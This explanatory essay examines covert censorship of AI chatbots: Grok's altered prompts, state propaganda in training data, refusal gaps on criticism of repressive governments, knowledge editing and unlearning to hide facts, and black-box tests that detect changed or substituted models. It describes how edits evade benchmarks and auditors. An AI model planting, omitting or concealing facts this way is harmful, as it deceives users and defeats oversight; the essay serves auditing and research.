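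The data are far too limited to support that conclusion. At most, DeepSeek Chat gave better answers in Chinese on four questions and in English on none. If language made no difference, all four would favor the same language one time in eight. Even a reliable difference would not show who caused it or why. Liu and colleagues also found that Chinese-developed models distinguished more sharply between China and other countries in English than in Chinese, but they did not attribute this to a plan to influence foreigners.

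### Grok's system prompt

In February 2025, users discovered that the system prompt for xAI's chatbot Grok contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the instruction, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the company, said that an employee had added it without approval.

In May, Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when X users asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company then began publishing Grok's prompts. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues) cites xAI's admission as an example of influence through direct control of a model.

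In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. This time xAI blamed an update to the code around the model and said the underlying language model was not the cause. It said the update had been active for 16 hours and had made the chatbot echo users' extremist posts.

The February instruction is the closest of these to a covert edit. It was secret, and it protected two named people from an accusation that Grok could still repeat about anyone else. It meets the motive condition only if the operator chose to suppress the accusation, and xAI says an employee acted alone. Outsiders have only the company's word for this, and users got the same skewed answers either way. The May and July incidents added political content instead of hiding it, and users noticed almost at once.

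### A plan to rewrite the training data

In June 2025 Musk also announced on X that xAI would use Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain the model on the result. Like filtering the training data, this would leave the model with no older version of history for fine-tuning to recover.

The announcement does not establish that xAI carried out Musk's plan. The company released Grok 4 the following month without publishing its training data, so outsiders could not check whether it had used a rewritten corpus. They could not tell from Grok's answers either, because a new system prompt or different post-training can also shift a model's politics.

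### State media in the training data

A government can influence a model without the developer's help. This is the main subject of a paper by Waight and colleagues, published in *Nature* in May 2026. The first five of its six studies are about China.

In the first study, Waight and colleagues looked for Chinese state propaganda in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models. They searched its 189 million Chinese-language documents for long passages in common with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, roughly 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known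 government or news sites, because other websites had copied the text. A developer that excluded state media sites would therefore still collect most of the matching documents.

Commercial developers do not publish their training data, so the second study tested their models for memorised propaganda. The researchers gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated text. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web. The propaganda, or copies of it, was therefore probably in their training data.

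The third study, by Waight and colleagues, tested the effect of such text. The researchers further pre-trained Llama 2 13B, an open-weight Meta model trained on little Chinese, on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar subjects, or ordinary web pages. They then asked the model about Chinese politics in Chinese. After only 6,400 scripted articles, its answer was more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a weaker effect in the same direction. When the researchers asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country.

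This is the only one of the six studies that changed the training data and observed the result, so it provides the best evidence of cause and effect. However, it imitates commercial training imperfectly, because it concentrated the propaganda at the end of training instead of mixing it in with the other data.

The fourth study put the same questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, translated into one language, without knowing which language each had come from. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On subjects other than China, they chose it about half the time, as they would by chance. When another model judged the answers, the effect was stronger for the larger models. It chose the answer to the Chinese question 84.0% of the time for GPT-4o compared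 with 72.6% for GPT-3.5, and 88.2% for Claude Opus compared with 68.8% for Claude Sonnet.

Researchers' questions may not resemble what people actually ask, so the fifth study repeated the comparison with 952 real questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The questions came from ChatGPT conversations and two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The answers were again more favourable in Chinese.

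The sixth study compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. The researchers asked models about each country's politics in that language and in English. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour its government. In the countries with the freest press, the answers in the two languages differed little, or the local-language answers were slightly less favourable.

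The sixth study is correlational, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways. The fourth and fifth have a similar weakness, since people who write in Chinese may view China more favourably for reasons unrelated to propaganda. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each result has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six together. The first three studies make that argument fairly strong for China, but the evidence for other countries is mostly the correlation in the sixth.

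None of this is a covert edit. Waight and colleagues believe the influence on models has so far been "indirect and unintentional". The Chinese government meant to shape what people read, and developers then trained models on the resulting web text. This censorship bias affected models from American companies that had no wish to please Beijing. It could become deliberate if governments began publishing text to influence models.

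### Ten models that avoid criticising repressive governments

In July 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its content decisions, published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a test of ten commercial models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. The Board asked the models for critical pamphlets, limericks and reasons to join a protest, writing in English as a user in Australia. Half the countries in the published examples, such as Chile, Japan and the United States, permit criticism of the authorities, while the rest, such as Thailand, Saudi Arabia and China, restrict or punish it. The cause of the test's results is unknown.

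The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* reports average refusal rates of 14% for permissive countries and 34% for restrictive ones. According to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), Anthropic's Claude agreed to write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles III, but declined to write one against the king of Thailand, the Saudi crown prince or China's leader.

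The Board could not determine why. It suggested that the models might have absorbed biases from their training data, or that companies might have weighed their legal risks. Concern for users' safety is another possibility, since protesting is more dangerous in Saudi Arabia than in Chile. That would explain why the models were more likely to tell users not to protest against governments that restrict speech, a finding quoted in Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*. It would not explain as well why an Australian would be refused a rude limerick.

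The refusal rates are consistent with all of these possible causes, which would require different remedies. Only a deliberate attempt to protect a government from criticism would meet the motive condition.

### America.gov

The cause of a change in a chatbot's answers can be unclear even when the change happens overnight, although an overnight change has fewer possible causes than a lasting difference between countries. The US government's America.gov chatbot is an example. The site launched on 29 September 2026 and runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. When a reporter asked that day whether there had been widespread fraud in the 2020 presidential election, the chatbot replied that official assessments had not found fraud on a scale that changed the outcome, which contradicted President Trump, who says that he won. Asked the same question the next day, it replied: "I do not provide political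 commentary or analysis of past elections." The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reported both answers and said it was unclear whether the administration had adjusted the settings.

Other reporters did not see a single, clean switch in the chatbot's answers. Weissert (2026), in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, reported that the answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch. The chatbot also declined to say whether he had been impeached or convicted of felonies. The article's headline attributes the change to the White House. But Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, found that the refusals were inconsistent. The chatbot refused to tell her who had won when she asked at about 9:15 the next morning, but it told a colleague in Arkansas that Joe Biden had won. It resumed answering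 her later that day.

David Nesting, a former technology official at the federal Office of Personnel Management, gave Lotz several innocent explanations. The question might be at the edge of what the model treats as too political, so whether it answers depends on chance. Gemini and Grok might handle the question differently. The site stores some answers for up to two hours, so users can receive old ones. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, agreed that chance could be responsible, but said that the chatbot's restrictions might also be steering it towards what the president or his party wants.

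A chatbot's shift from answering a question to refusing it could be due to chance. If it refused half the time at random, a reporter who asked once on each of two days would see an answer followed by a refusal one time in four, even if nobody had changed anything. But several news organisations received direct answers soon after the launch and refusals only later, which suggests that something did change. It could have been a new instruction from the government, an update by Google or xAI, or a switch from one model to the other.

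The official statements did not clarify whether the chatbot had been given a political instruction. The White House said that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information, and the General Services Administration, a federal agency that Lotz asked about the chatbot's restrictions, did not immediately respond. If there was such an instruction, it did not cover everything that might embarrass the president, since on the day of the refusals the chatbot still rejected his claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever.

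### Why unlearning and editing could go unnoticed

None of these cases is a confirmed use of unlearning or knowledge editing to censor a deployed model. That is only weak evidence that operators have not tried it, because most of the cases came to light through signs that a change to the weights need not produce. Kimi's filter returned an error, users found the instruction in Grok's prompt, and America.gov refused a question it had answered the day before. An edit that made a model give a false but fluent account of an event would have left none of these signs, and surveys that count refusals would have recorded the account as an ordinary answer. Even someone who noticed the false account would struggle to tell whether it came from an edit or from something else that had changed in a new version of the model.

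If outsiders could confirm one covert edit in twenty, a single edit would have a 95% chance of going unconfirmed. Finding no confirmed cases in an exhaustive search of the public record would therefore barely help distinguish one edit from none. With ten edits, the chance of no confirmed case would fall to about 60%, so a long absence of confirmed cases would be evidence against widespread use. This holds only if the one-in-twenty rate is right, and nobody has measured that rate for deployed models.

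## Does cheap forgetting make covert censorship more likely?

Nobody has confirmed that an operator used unlearning or knowledge editing to censor a deployed model, so the claim that these methods make covert censorship likelier rests on an argument about incentives. It has five premises:

- Operators can make targeted changes to a model cheaply.
- Some operators want to hide facts or viewpoints.
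- Users will not notice the changes.
- Enough people rely on the model for the changes to matter.
- Existing tools, such as system prompts and filters, do not already do the job as well.

The last premise is the weakest, and much of the answer depends on it.

### The case that editing is dangerous

Paul Youssef and colleagues made the strongest version of the argument in 2025, in *Position*. They give four reasons why knowledge editing would attract people with bad intentions. First, free software libraries let people with little programming skill edit many different models. Second, an edit takes seconds or minutes, and ROME needs only one example of the new fact, whereas full fine-tuning typically needs thousands. Third, the new answer usually appears even when the user rewords the question. Fourth, editing is stealthy, by which they mean that it leaves the model's unrelated knowledge and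 general abilities unchanged. That is a narrower claim than the premise that users won't notice, but they also argue that people who spot a false answer will probably blame it on the model's poor performance.

*Position* also answers three objections. One is that editing ruins models, because a single ROME edit has sometimes made a model collapse and long series of edits have made models forget. Youssef and colleagues reply that small changes to the software prevented the collapses and that other types of editing method seemed to avoid these side effects. Newer methods that still work after thousands of edits support their reply.

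Another objection is that most people use hosted services such as ChatGPT, not altered copies of open models. The reply is that journalists and organisations with private data often prefer open models, that their writing reaches people who never use a model themselves, and that an employee could alter a hosted model. The main threat in *Position* is an outsider who alters a model and uploads it under a familiar name. The objection has less force against covert censorship than against that threat, because the operator of a popular chatbot already has users.

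The remaining objection is that unedited models are already biased and often wrong, so editing adds no new risk. Youssef and colleagues answer that people usually detect bias and misinformation by looking for systematic patterns, which a change to one fact may not produce. This is a good reason to worry that edits will go undetected, but it doesn't show that a censor would choose editing over an easier tool.

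### How well planted facts hold up

In experiments on malicious editing, models usually give the planted answer when asked the expected question, but do so less reliably when asked in other ways. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, planted false claims in five open models with seven or eight billion weights. Editing Llama-3-8B with ROME raised the share of direct questions that it answered with the false claim from 1% to 90% for claims about everyday subjects, such as that vaccines contain microchips, and from 2% to 52% for claims about obscure technical subjects. When the question used another name for the subject, such as "immunizations" for vaccines, the rates after editing were 72% for everyday subjects and 29% for obscure ones. The 1974 miners' shooting is closer to the obscure subjects, and people may know it by several names.

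The edits barely changed the model's scores on general tests. Accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions, for instance, fell from 62.4% to 61.1%. But those tests did not detect that planting one sexist sentence in Llama-3-8B made its answers more biased about race, religion and sexual orientation as well as gender. Chen and colleagues did not test whether a false account of one event would distort a model's account of others.

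*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied how planted falsehoods affect a model's reasoning. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B edited with ROME, which rewrites weights, and WISE, which uses a side memory.

| Measure | Before editing | After ROME | After WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the planted answer to a direct question | 22% | 99% | 100% |
| Gives it to closely related questions | 22% | 58% | 99% |
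| Keeps its previous answers on unrelated facts | – | 42% | 100% |
| Draws the right conclusion from several facts, including planted ones | 13–16% | 21% | 48% |

ROME disturbed more than half of the unrelated answers, but scores on general tests again fell by only about a point. Standard benchmarks would therefore have revealed almost none of this damage, though questions about other facts could have exposed it. As with ordinary edits, the model repeats a planted fact but usually fails to reason from it.

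Even the high success rates may be misleading. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that earlier studies used tests that were too easy. One of their examples is an edit to make a model say that the photographer Grete Stern married Horacio Coppola. The usual test supplied the correct earlier tokens as the model answered, so if the model made a mistake after "Horacio", the test corrected it before the next token. It also cut the answer off at the expected length, so a model that gave the right name and then contradicted itself still passed. When Yang and colleagues let models answer freely, the average success rate was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in the older tests. After 1,000 successive edits, it was about 10%.

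That average covers six methods with very different results. ROME succeeded on 69% of questions in Llama-3-8B and WISE on only 12%, so WISE's perfect score in the table above probably reflects the test more than the method. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports that edited models often give the new answer even when the question means the opposite, which suggests that many edits attach an answer to certain words without changing the knowledge stored in the model.

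However, an operator that wants to hide one shooting doesn't need edits to work well on average. It can test each edit on many questions, redo the ones that fail and switch methods if necessary. Targeted changes therefore still take little effort, though more than the timings suggest.

### Who would want to hide a fact precisely

There is plenty of demand for political control over models. China's 2023 rules for generative AI, cited by Liu and colleagues, require providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. But these rules create little demand for precision. Liu and colleagues argue that an authoritarian state benefits from leaving some criticism visible, because it reveals corruption and failing policies. A company has no such reason to leave criticism visible. It risks punishment if it blocks too little, so it tends to block too much, and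 a crude filter is enough for that.

Such a company also has little need to hide that it censors, since many of its users already assume it does. Precision and secrecy are more valuable to an operator whose users would be angry if they discovered the change. This might be a company that operates in a country with a free press and wants to protect its owner from criticism or please a government that buys its services. The instruction in Grok's prompt that shielded Elon Musk and Donald Trump shows that someone inside a company like this may try to do this.

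### What users would notice

Liu and colleagues point out that outsiders can find and count deleted social media posts, whereas only the user who receives a refusal sees it. When a model omits a fact instead, even that user sees nothing unusual. Assistants also leave out important facts for innocent reasons, so a missing sentence about the miners would not stand out. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested assistants that had stored information about a user, such as a preference for short answers, and found that five models silently omitted facts that mattered for the user's decision at rates from 7% to 49%.

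Users are more likely to notice a chatbot that argues. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot for 3,160 people and secretly instructed some copies to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of covert arguing moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The 1-point estimate is too small to distinguish from zero on its own, although a broader measure of opinion showed a slight shift.

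The effect was weak partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage economic questions. Even people who received the arguments moved only about a fifth as far as those in the open conversation. Users of the covertly persuasive chatbot also rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

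### Why leaving out a fact is different

These results are good evidence against the idea that a secret instruction could easily turn public opinion, but weaker evidence about censorship. A chatbot instructed to persuade has to work in arguments that may seem out of place, while an edited model simply gives its altered account when someone asks about the strike. Omission also differs from persuasion in that it prevents a change of opinion that the truth would have caused. Someone who has never heard of the shooting might think equally well of the army before and after reading the edited account, in which case a survey like the one by Velez and colleagues would record no effect.

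An omission can affect only people who ask about the subject, and they can be numerous on a large service even if they are a small share of its users. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic, which found that elections and voting accounted for about 0.51% of US conversations with its chatbot Claude in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. A strike from 1974 would come up far less often. If it came up in one conversation in 100,000, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still give the edited account 1,000 times a day, mostly to people who wanted to learn about the strike.

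Such people may be easier to influence. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 299 Americans consulted a chatbot while forming opinions on obscure political topics and dividing a city's budget. Participants were not told that some of the chatbots had a liberal or conservative bias. About 81% of the first questions on the obscure topics just asked what the topic was. People's opinions generally shifted towards the chatbot's bias, even when it opposed their own party. In the budget task, Democrats who consulted the conservative chatbot cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points. Recognising the bias did not seem to protect people, although this evidence is only correlational. The experiment required at least three exchanges on each task, so it resembles the open conversation in the later study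 more than ordinary use.

Historical summaries are closer to the case of the miners. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) found that people who read AI-written summaries of historical events did better on knowledge tests than people who read expert blog posts or Wikipedia articles. The same group's *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026) reported that such summaries can also influence readers' opinions. According to Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), this happened even when nobody had intended the summaries to persuade. If people learn history well from a chatbot, a gap in its account probably matters, but neither study measured the effect of leaving a fact out.

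### Whether other sources would correct the gap

A user who doesn't suspect a gap has no reason to ask a rival model or search the web. Chen and Yang studied this in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019) by giving university students in Beijing free tools to bypass China's internet censorship for 18 months. Fewer than 5% of the students who received no further encouragement used the tools to read foreign news, according to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a Stanford summary of the research.

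Other students received newsletters about foreign websites and small payments for doing well on news quizzes. They began reading foreign news and continued after the payments stopped. They became 42.4% more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong, and they trusted China's government 21.3% less than students without exposure to the uncensored internet. The missing information would therefore have changed many students' views, but most did not look for it. Yang told the American Economic Association that people need guidance on where to look.

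These students lived under censorship, and they may have underestimated foreign news because they had seen so little of it. People who use several news sources and chatbots are more likely to come across a conflicting account. Web search inside the chatbot offers better protection, unless the operator also controls the results.

### Why simpler tools may be enough

The main objection to the argument is that an operator could hide the shooting with one sentence in the system prompt. The change is easy to reverse, costs almost nothing and doesn't damage the model.

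Prompts also often work better than edits. When Chen and colleagues put a false claim about an everyday subject in the prompt, the five models repeated it in answer to 76% to 99% of direct questions, compared with 45% to 90% after editing with ROME. Mao and colleagues used prompt-based methods on GPT-4, whose weights they could not change. With the best method, GPT-4 adopted 94% of the planted facts and gave the right final answer to 69% of questions that required reasoning from several facts. A capable model can work out what follows from an instruction, but it usually fails to do this with a fact edited into its weights.

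If a prompt is too easy to discover, the operator can use ordinary post-training. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* documents that DeepSeek's R1 gives answers that appear responsive but leave out key points. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a similar shift away from open refusals in Chinese models that process images and text. Nothing suggests that the developers needed unlearning or knowledge editing to do this.

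The objection becomes clearer if we write out the operator's decision. Let $B$ be the benefit of hiding a fact, $C$ the cost of the work, $p$ the probability of exposure and $L$ the loss that exposure would cause. The operator gains from a covert edit if

$$B > C + pL$$

New methods make censorship more likely only if they reduce the right-hand side below what existing tools already offer. Suppose exposure would cost a company $100 million and has a probability of 1%, so the expected loss $pL$ is $1 million. Cutting the cost of the work from $10,000 to $10 would hardly affect the decision, whereas halving the probability of exposure would reduce the expected loss by $500,000. For a company with a reputation to lose, cheap forgetting therefore matters mainly if it is also harder to discover.

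### What forgetting methods might add

Editing and some unlearning methods produce no visible refusal, which supporters of the argument could cite as an advantage over prompting. But an operator can also prompt a model to leave out an event, such as a shooting, and answer the rest of the question normally, so the advantage is small.

Censoring a model by changing its weights leaves nothing in the system prompt for users to extract or for the operator to publish. As more companies publish their prompts, an operator with something to hide has more reason to make the change elsewhere. Ordinary post-training would also keep it out of the prompt, but editing may have the advantage of needing less material. Colleagues could stumble on hundreds of training conversations about one strike more easily than on a short script containing a single fact. But this is a guess about how companies work, and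 an employee acting alone can also change a prompt, as xAI says happened with Grok.

Unlike a system prompt, changes to the weights also persist in copies of the model. But so do the effects of ordinary post-training, and further training may weaken edits. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited models and then fine-tuned them on unrelated material, as people who download a model often do. In one case, the success rate of 1,000 edits to Llama-2 fell from 93% to 50%. On one of the two sets of facts tested, light fine-tuning reduced the success rate by an average of about 29%, and full fine-tuning by 38%, with large differences between models. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) also found edited facts vulnerable to later training on unrelated data.

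Partial survival is a particular problem for a censor. If a false history of the strike depended on five edits, each with an independent 70% chance of surviving, the whole story would survive only about one time in six. The people who hold the copies can also deliberately work against the censorship, and cheap editing helps them as well as the censor. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), independent groups have reduced R1's political refusals by fine-tuning it on factual answers, and others have done so by finding and removing the weights most associated with censorship.

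The strongest reply is that *distillation* can turn the suppression of a skill into something close to removal. Distillation means training a new model on an existing model's outputs, and developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) made small models unlearn either Korean or multiplication and division, then trained new models to imitate them. The new models also lacked the skill, and they relearned it much more slowly than the models they imitated. Some were almost as slow as a model that had never been trained on it.

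Unlearning may have an advantage here over training a model to refuse. A model that only refuses to discuss the shooting in conversation may still predict the next words of a newspaper article about it, and a new model could learn the story from those predictions. Unlearning lowers the probability that the model assigns to those words. Still, research that Ko cites suggests that R1's restrictions passed to models trained on its output, so ordinary censorship can also spread to new models.

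Lee and colleagues removed broad skills, and their Korean test used models with about 100 million weights, so it is unclear whether the result holds for removing knowledge of one event from a large model. The new model would also have to avoid learning about the shooting from other training data. Training a new model is also expensive. Even a version of the method that used less computing needed 60% to 80% of the computing required to retrain a model on perfectly filtered data. The extra expense is small only for a developer that already planned to distil the model.

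Easier unlearning therefore probably makes little difference to an operator that runs a hosted chatbot and keeps its prompt secret, since it could censor a topic by adding one sentence to the prompt. It is more useful to a developer that publishes its prompts but wants to conceal a small change, or that plans to distil an altered model into others. For most of these developers, the main alternative is ordinary post-training, which already hides a change from anyone reading the prompt. The new methods are likely to change the decision only when the censor needs to alter a few facts with little training material, or wants the knowledge to be missing from the next model as well.

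## Detecting changes from a model's answers alone

In the operator's calculation, the probability of exposure $p$ depends on what outsiders can find out. From a hosted model's answers, and from log-probabilities where the service returns them, they can investigate three separate questions:

- Has the model changed?
- Did someone make it unlearn something, or edit it?
- Which subject did the change affect?

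Outsiders can now detect many changes cheaply. Recognising unlearning is much harder, and the main study of it used models that the researchers had altered themselves. Finding the affected subject is fairly easy if the model refuses to discuss it, but hard if the model just leaves it out.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

A test for change compares earlier answers to a prompt with new ones. The tester assumes that both sets came from the same model (the *null hypothesis*) and rejects this assumption only if the sets differ by more than chance would plausibly produce. Some difference is normal because models choose tokens at random. Even log-probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, because a service processes each request together with others and may send it to different hardware.

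Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x" as a prompt and ask for one token in reply, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. They repeat the request in both periods and average the results for each token. If $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the averages for token $i$ in the two periods, and $n$ different tokens appear, the overall difference is

$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)} \right|$$

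Suppose that three tokens appear, with averages of −0.10, −2.60 and −4.00 in the first period and −0.16, −2.30 and −3.88 in the second. The differences are 0.06, 0.30 and 0.12, so their mean, $S$, is 0.16. To find out whether 0.16 is unusual, the software pools all the replies, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recalculates $S$. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give a value of 0.16 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation and the tester concludes that something has changed.

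An unrelated prompt, such as the letter "x", can reveal a change to a model's answers about miners. Ordinary fine-tuning shifts nearly all of a model's weights a little, which slightly alters its response to almost any prompt.

To measure how small a change the test can detect, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding random noise. The table compares their test with two older ones. The score is the probability that a test rates a changed model as more different than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

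| What the test compares | Score | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Wording of 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

At OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1, log-probability tracking is about 1,000 times cheaper than the alternatives. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning on a single conversation.

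All three tests performed poorly on LoRA fine-tuning, which restricts each weight change to a low-rank matrix. In a small Qwen model, one LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one ordinary step. ROME also makes a low-rank change, and its formula minimises the effect on unrelated text. Its edits might therefore be hard to detect from a model's response to the letter "x", but the experiment did not include any knowledge edits.

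Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 *endpoints* every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is one model as served by one provider. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details.

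### When a service returns only text

Most endpoints do not return log-probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed a test for these services that uses the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. The software divides every token's score by the temperature $T$ before converting the scores into probabilities. If two tokens lead all the others and their scores differ by $\delta$, the model chooses the higher-scoring one with probability

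$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\delta / T}}$$

If a model is choosing between two tokens with tied scores, each has a 50% chance of being picked at any temperature. If an alteration to the model separates the scores by just 0.05, the higher-scoring token's probability rises to only 51% at the normal temperature of 1, but to 99% at a temperature of 0.01. A prompt that produces a tie, which Chauvin and colleagues call a *border input*, is therefore extremely sensitive to small changes in the model when the temperature is low.

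Exact ties, which should almost never happen, are common because computers round the scores and conditions on the server vary. To find them, the researchers send many short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that get more than one answer. They record 50 answers to each of five of these border inputs, then later ask for three more answers to each and compare the two sets. An unchanged model would still output the same one of two tied tokens all three times in a quarter of cases, so the test needs several border inputs.

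This method scored 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year. The best earlier test that used only text scored 0.88 and cost $67, about 30 times as much. For a single step of fine-tuning, this method scored 0.87. The researchers found border inputs on 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints they searched.

Researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. The provider Together AI confirmed one of these changes in its public changelog. It had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to one with 14 billion.

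### What an alarm means

Suppose an auditor checks 100 endpoints every day with a test that detects 95% of changes and gives a false alarm for 1% of unchanged endpoints. On a day when two endpoints have changed, the auditor can expect $2 \times 0.95 = 1.9$ real alarms and $98 \times 0.01 \approx 1$ false one. About a third of the alarms are false, and the auditor can't tell from any of them what changed.

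Two changes in a day is also more than an auditor should usually expect. Log-probability monitoring found 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, or about one every four days across 100 endpoints. At that rate, the auditor's test would give four or five false alarms for every real one. Chauvin and colleagues reduced this problem by counting a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. A threshold that strict will miss some small changes.

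A change that a test correctly detects could come from new hardware, a revised system prompt or a safety update as easily as from a covert edit. Even so, an investigator can use a test that costs 14 cents a year to decide when to look more closely, and at which model.

### Whether a host serves the model it advertises

Outsiders can run their own copy of an open-weight model and compare its answers with the host's, so they don't need old answers from the host. This could expose a host that has secretly fine-tuned the model or given it a censoring system prompt.

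Asking the model what it is does not work. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models usually named only their family and developer, and that a system prompt could often make them claim to be Llama. They also trained classifiers to distinguish a model's writing from that of a *quantized* version, which stores the same weights less precisely to save memory. The classifiers' accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%, no better than guessing. Similar classifiers can tell entirely different models apart with about 98% accuracy.

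*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares the host's model with the auditor's own copy. For each prompt, the auditor gets one answer from the host and many from the copy, then ranks them all by how predictable their wording is under the copy. If the models are the same, the host's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so over many prompts about a tenth of its answers should land in the lowest tenth. If they cluster instead, the models differ. Zhu and colleagues tested this on quantized models, fine-tuned models, hidden system prompts and complete substitutions, and it outperformed two earlier tests given the same number of requests. A host may treat test queries differently from ordinary ones, so the test uses prompts that resemble everyday requests.

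Honest hosts also complicate detection, because they change how a model writes. They choose their own temperature, discourage repetition or add a default system prompt, often without documenting it. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, adjusted two earlier tests, including the one by Zhu and colleagues, to tolerate these differences. With 200 requests and short answers, neither adjusted test could detect a host that secretly sent a tenth of its requests to another model.

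*API-TAIL* proposes a test that first adjusts for anything that makes the whole batch of answers more or less predictable, then counts the individual answers that still look surprising for the advertised model. On 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The test was also tried on hosts that substituted another model a tenth of the time. With 200 requests, it caught the host in at least 69% of trials for 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and settings. It caught none for one combination, where the substitute was the previous release of the advertised model, which was the same size and came from the same developer. A copy of the advertised model in which only the account of one event had been altered would be even more similar to the original.

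*KBF* (2026) also points out that some popular tools for identifying models don't estimate how often they would wrongly flag an honest host. None of these comparisons can reveal an edit that the developer made before publishing the weights, because the host's copy and the auditor's would both contain it.

### Traces of unlearning in unrelated answers

Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) found in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* that unlearning can leave recognisable traces in a model's answers, even on subjects unrelated to what it forgot. To make models forget the hazardous knowledge covered by the WMDP test, they used RMU, which replaces the unwanted subject with noise, and NPO, a restrained form of gradient ascent.

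A model unlearned with RMU often garbles its answers about the forgotten subject, but its answers on other subjects read normally. According to Paper Notes' summary of *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, the original and unlearned versions of Yi-34B both correctly answered a question about methods for grouping geographic data and gave plausible explanations.

To look for less visible differences, Chen and colleagues put the same questions to the original and unlearned versions of each model. They converted every answer into a list of numbers that represents its content and style, and trained a classifier, a small neural network, to predict which version had written it. Half of the training questions came from WMDP and half from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on models unlearned with RMU, given only the text of one answer, compared with 50% for guessing.

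| Model | Questions on the forgotten subject | General knowledge | Everyday conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | – | 54% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93% | 79% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | – | 77% | – |
| Yi-34B | 94% | 96% | 87% |

The figure for Qwen comes from Wizwand's *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)*, a list of benchmark results. Chen and colleagues conclude that unlearning is easier to detect in larger models. The best and worst results fit this conclusion, but the evidence covers only four models from different developers, and unlearning was slightly harder to detect in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen than in the smaller Llama.

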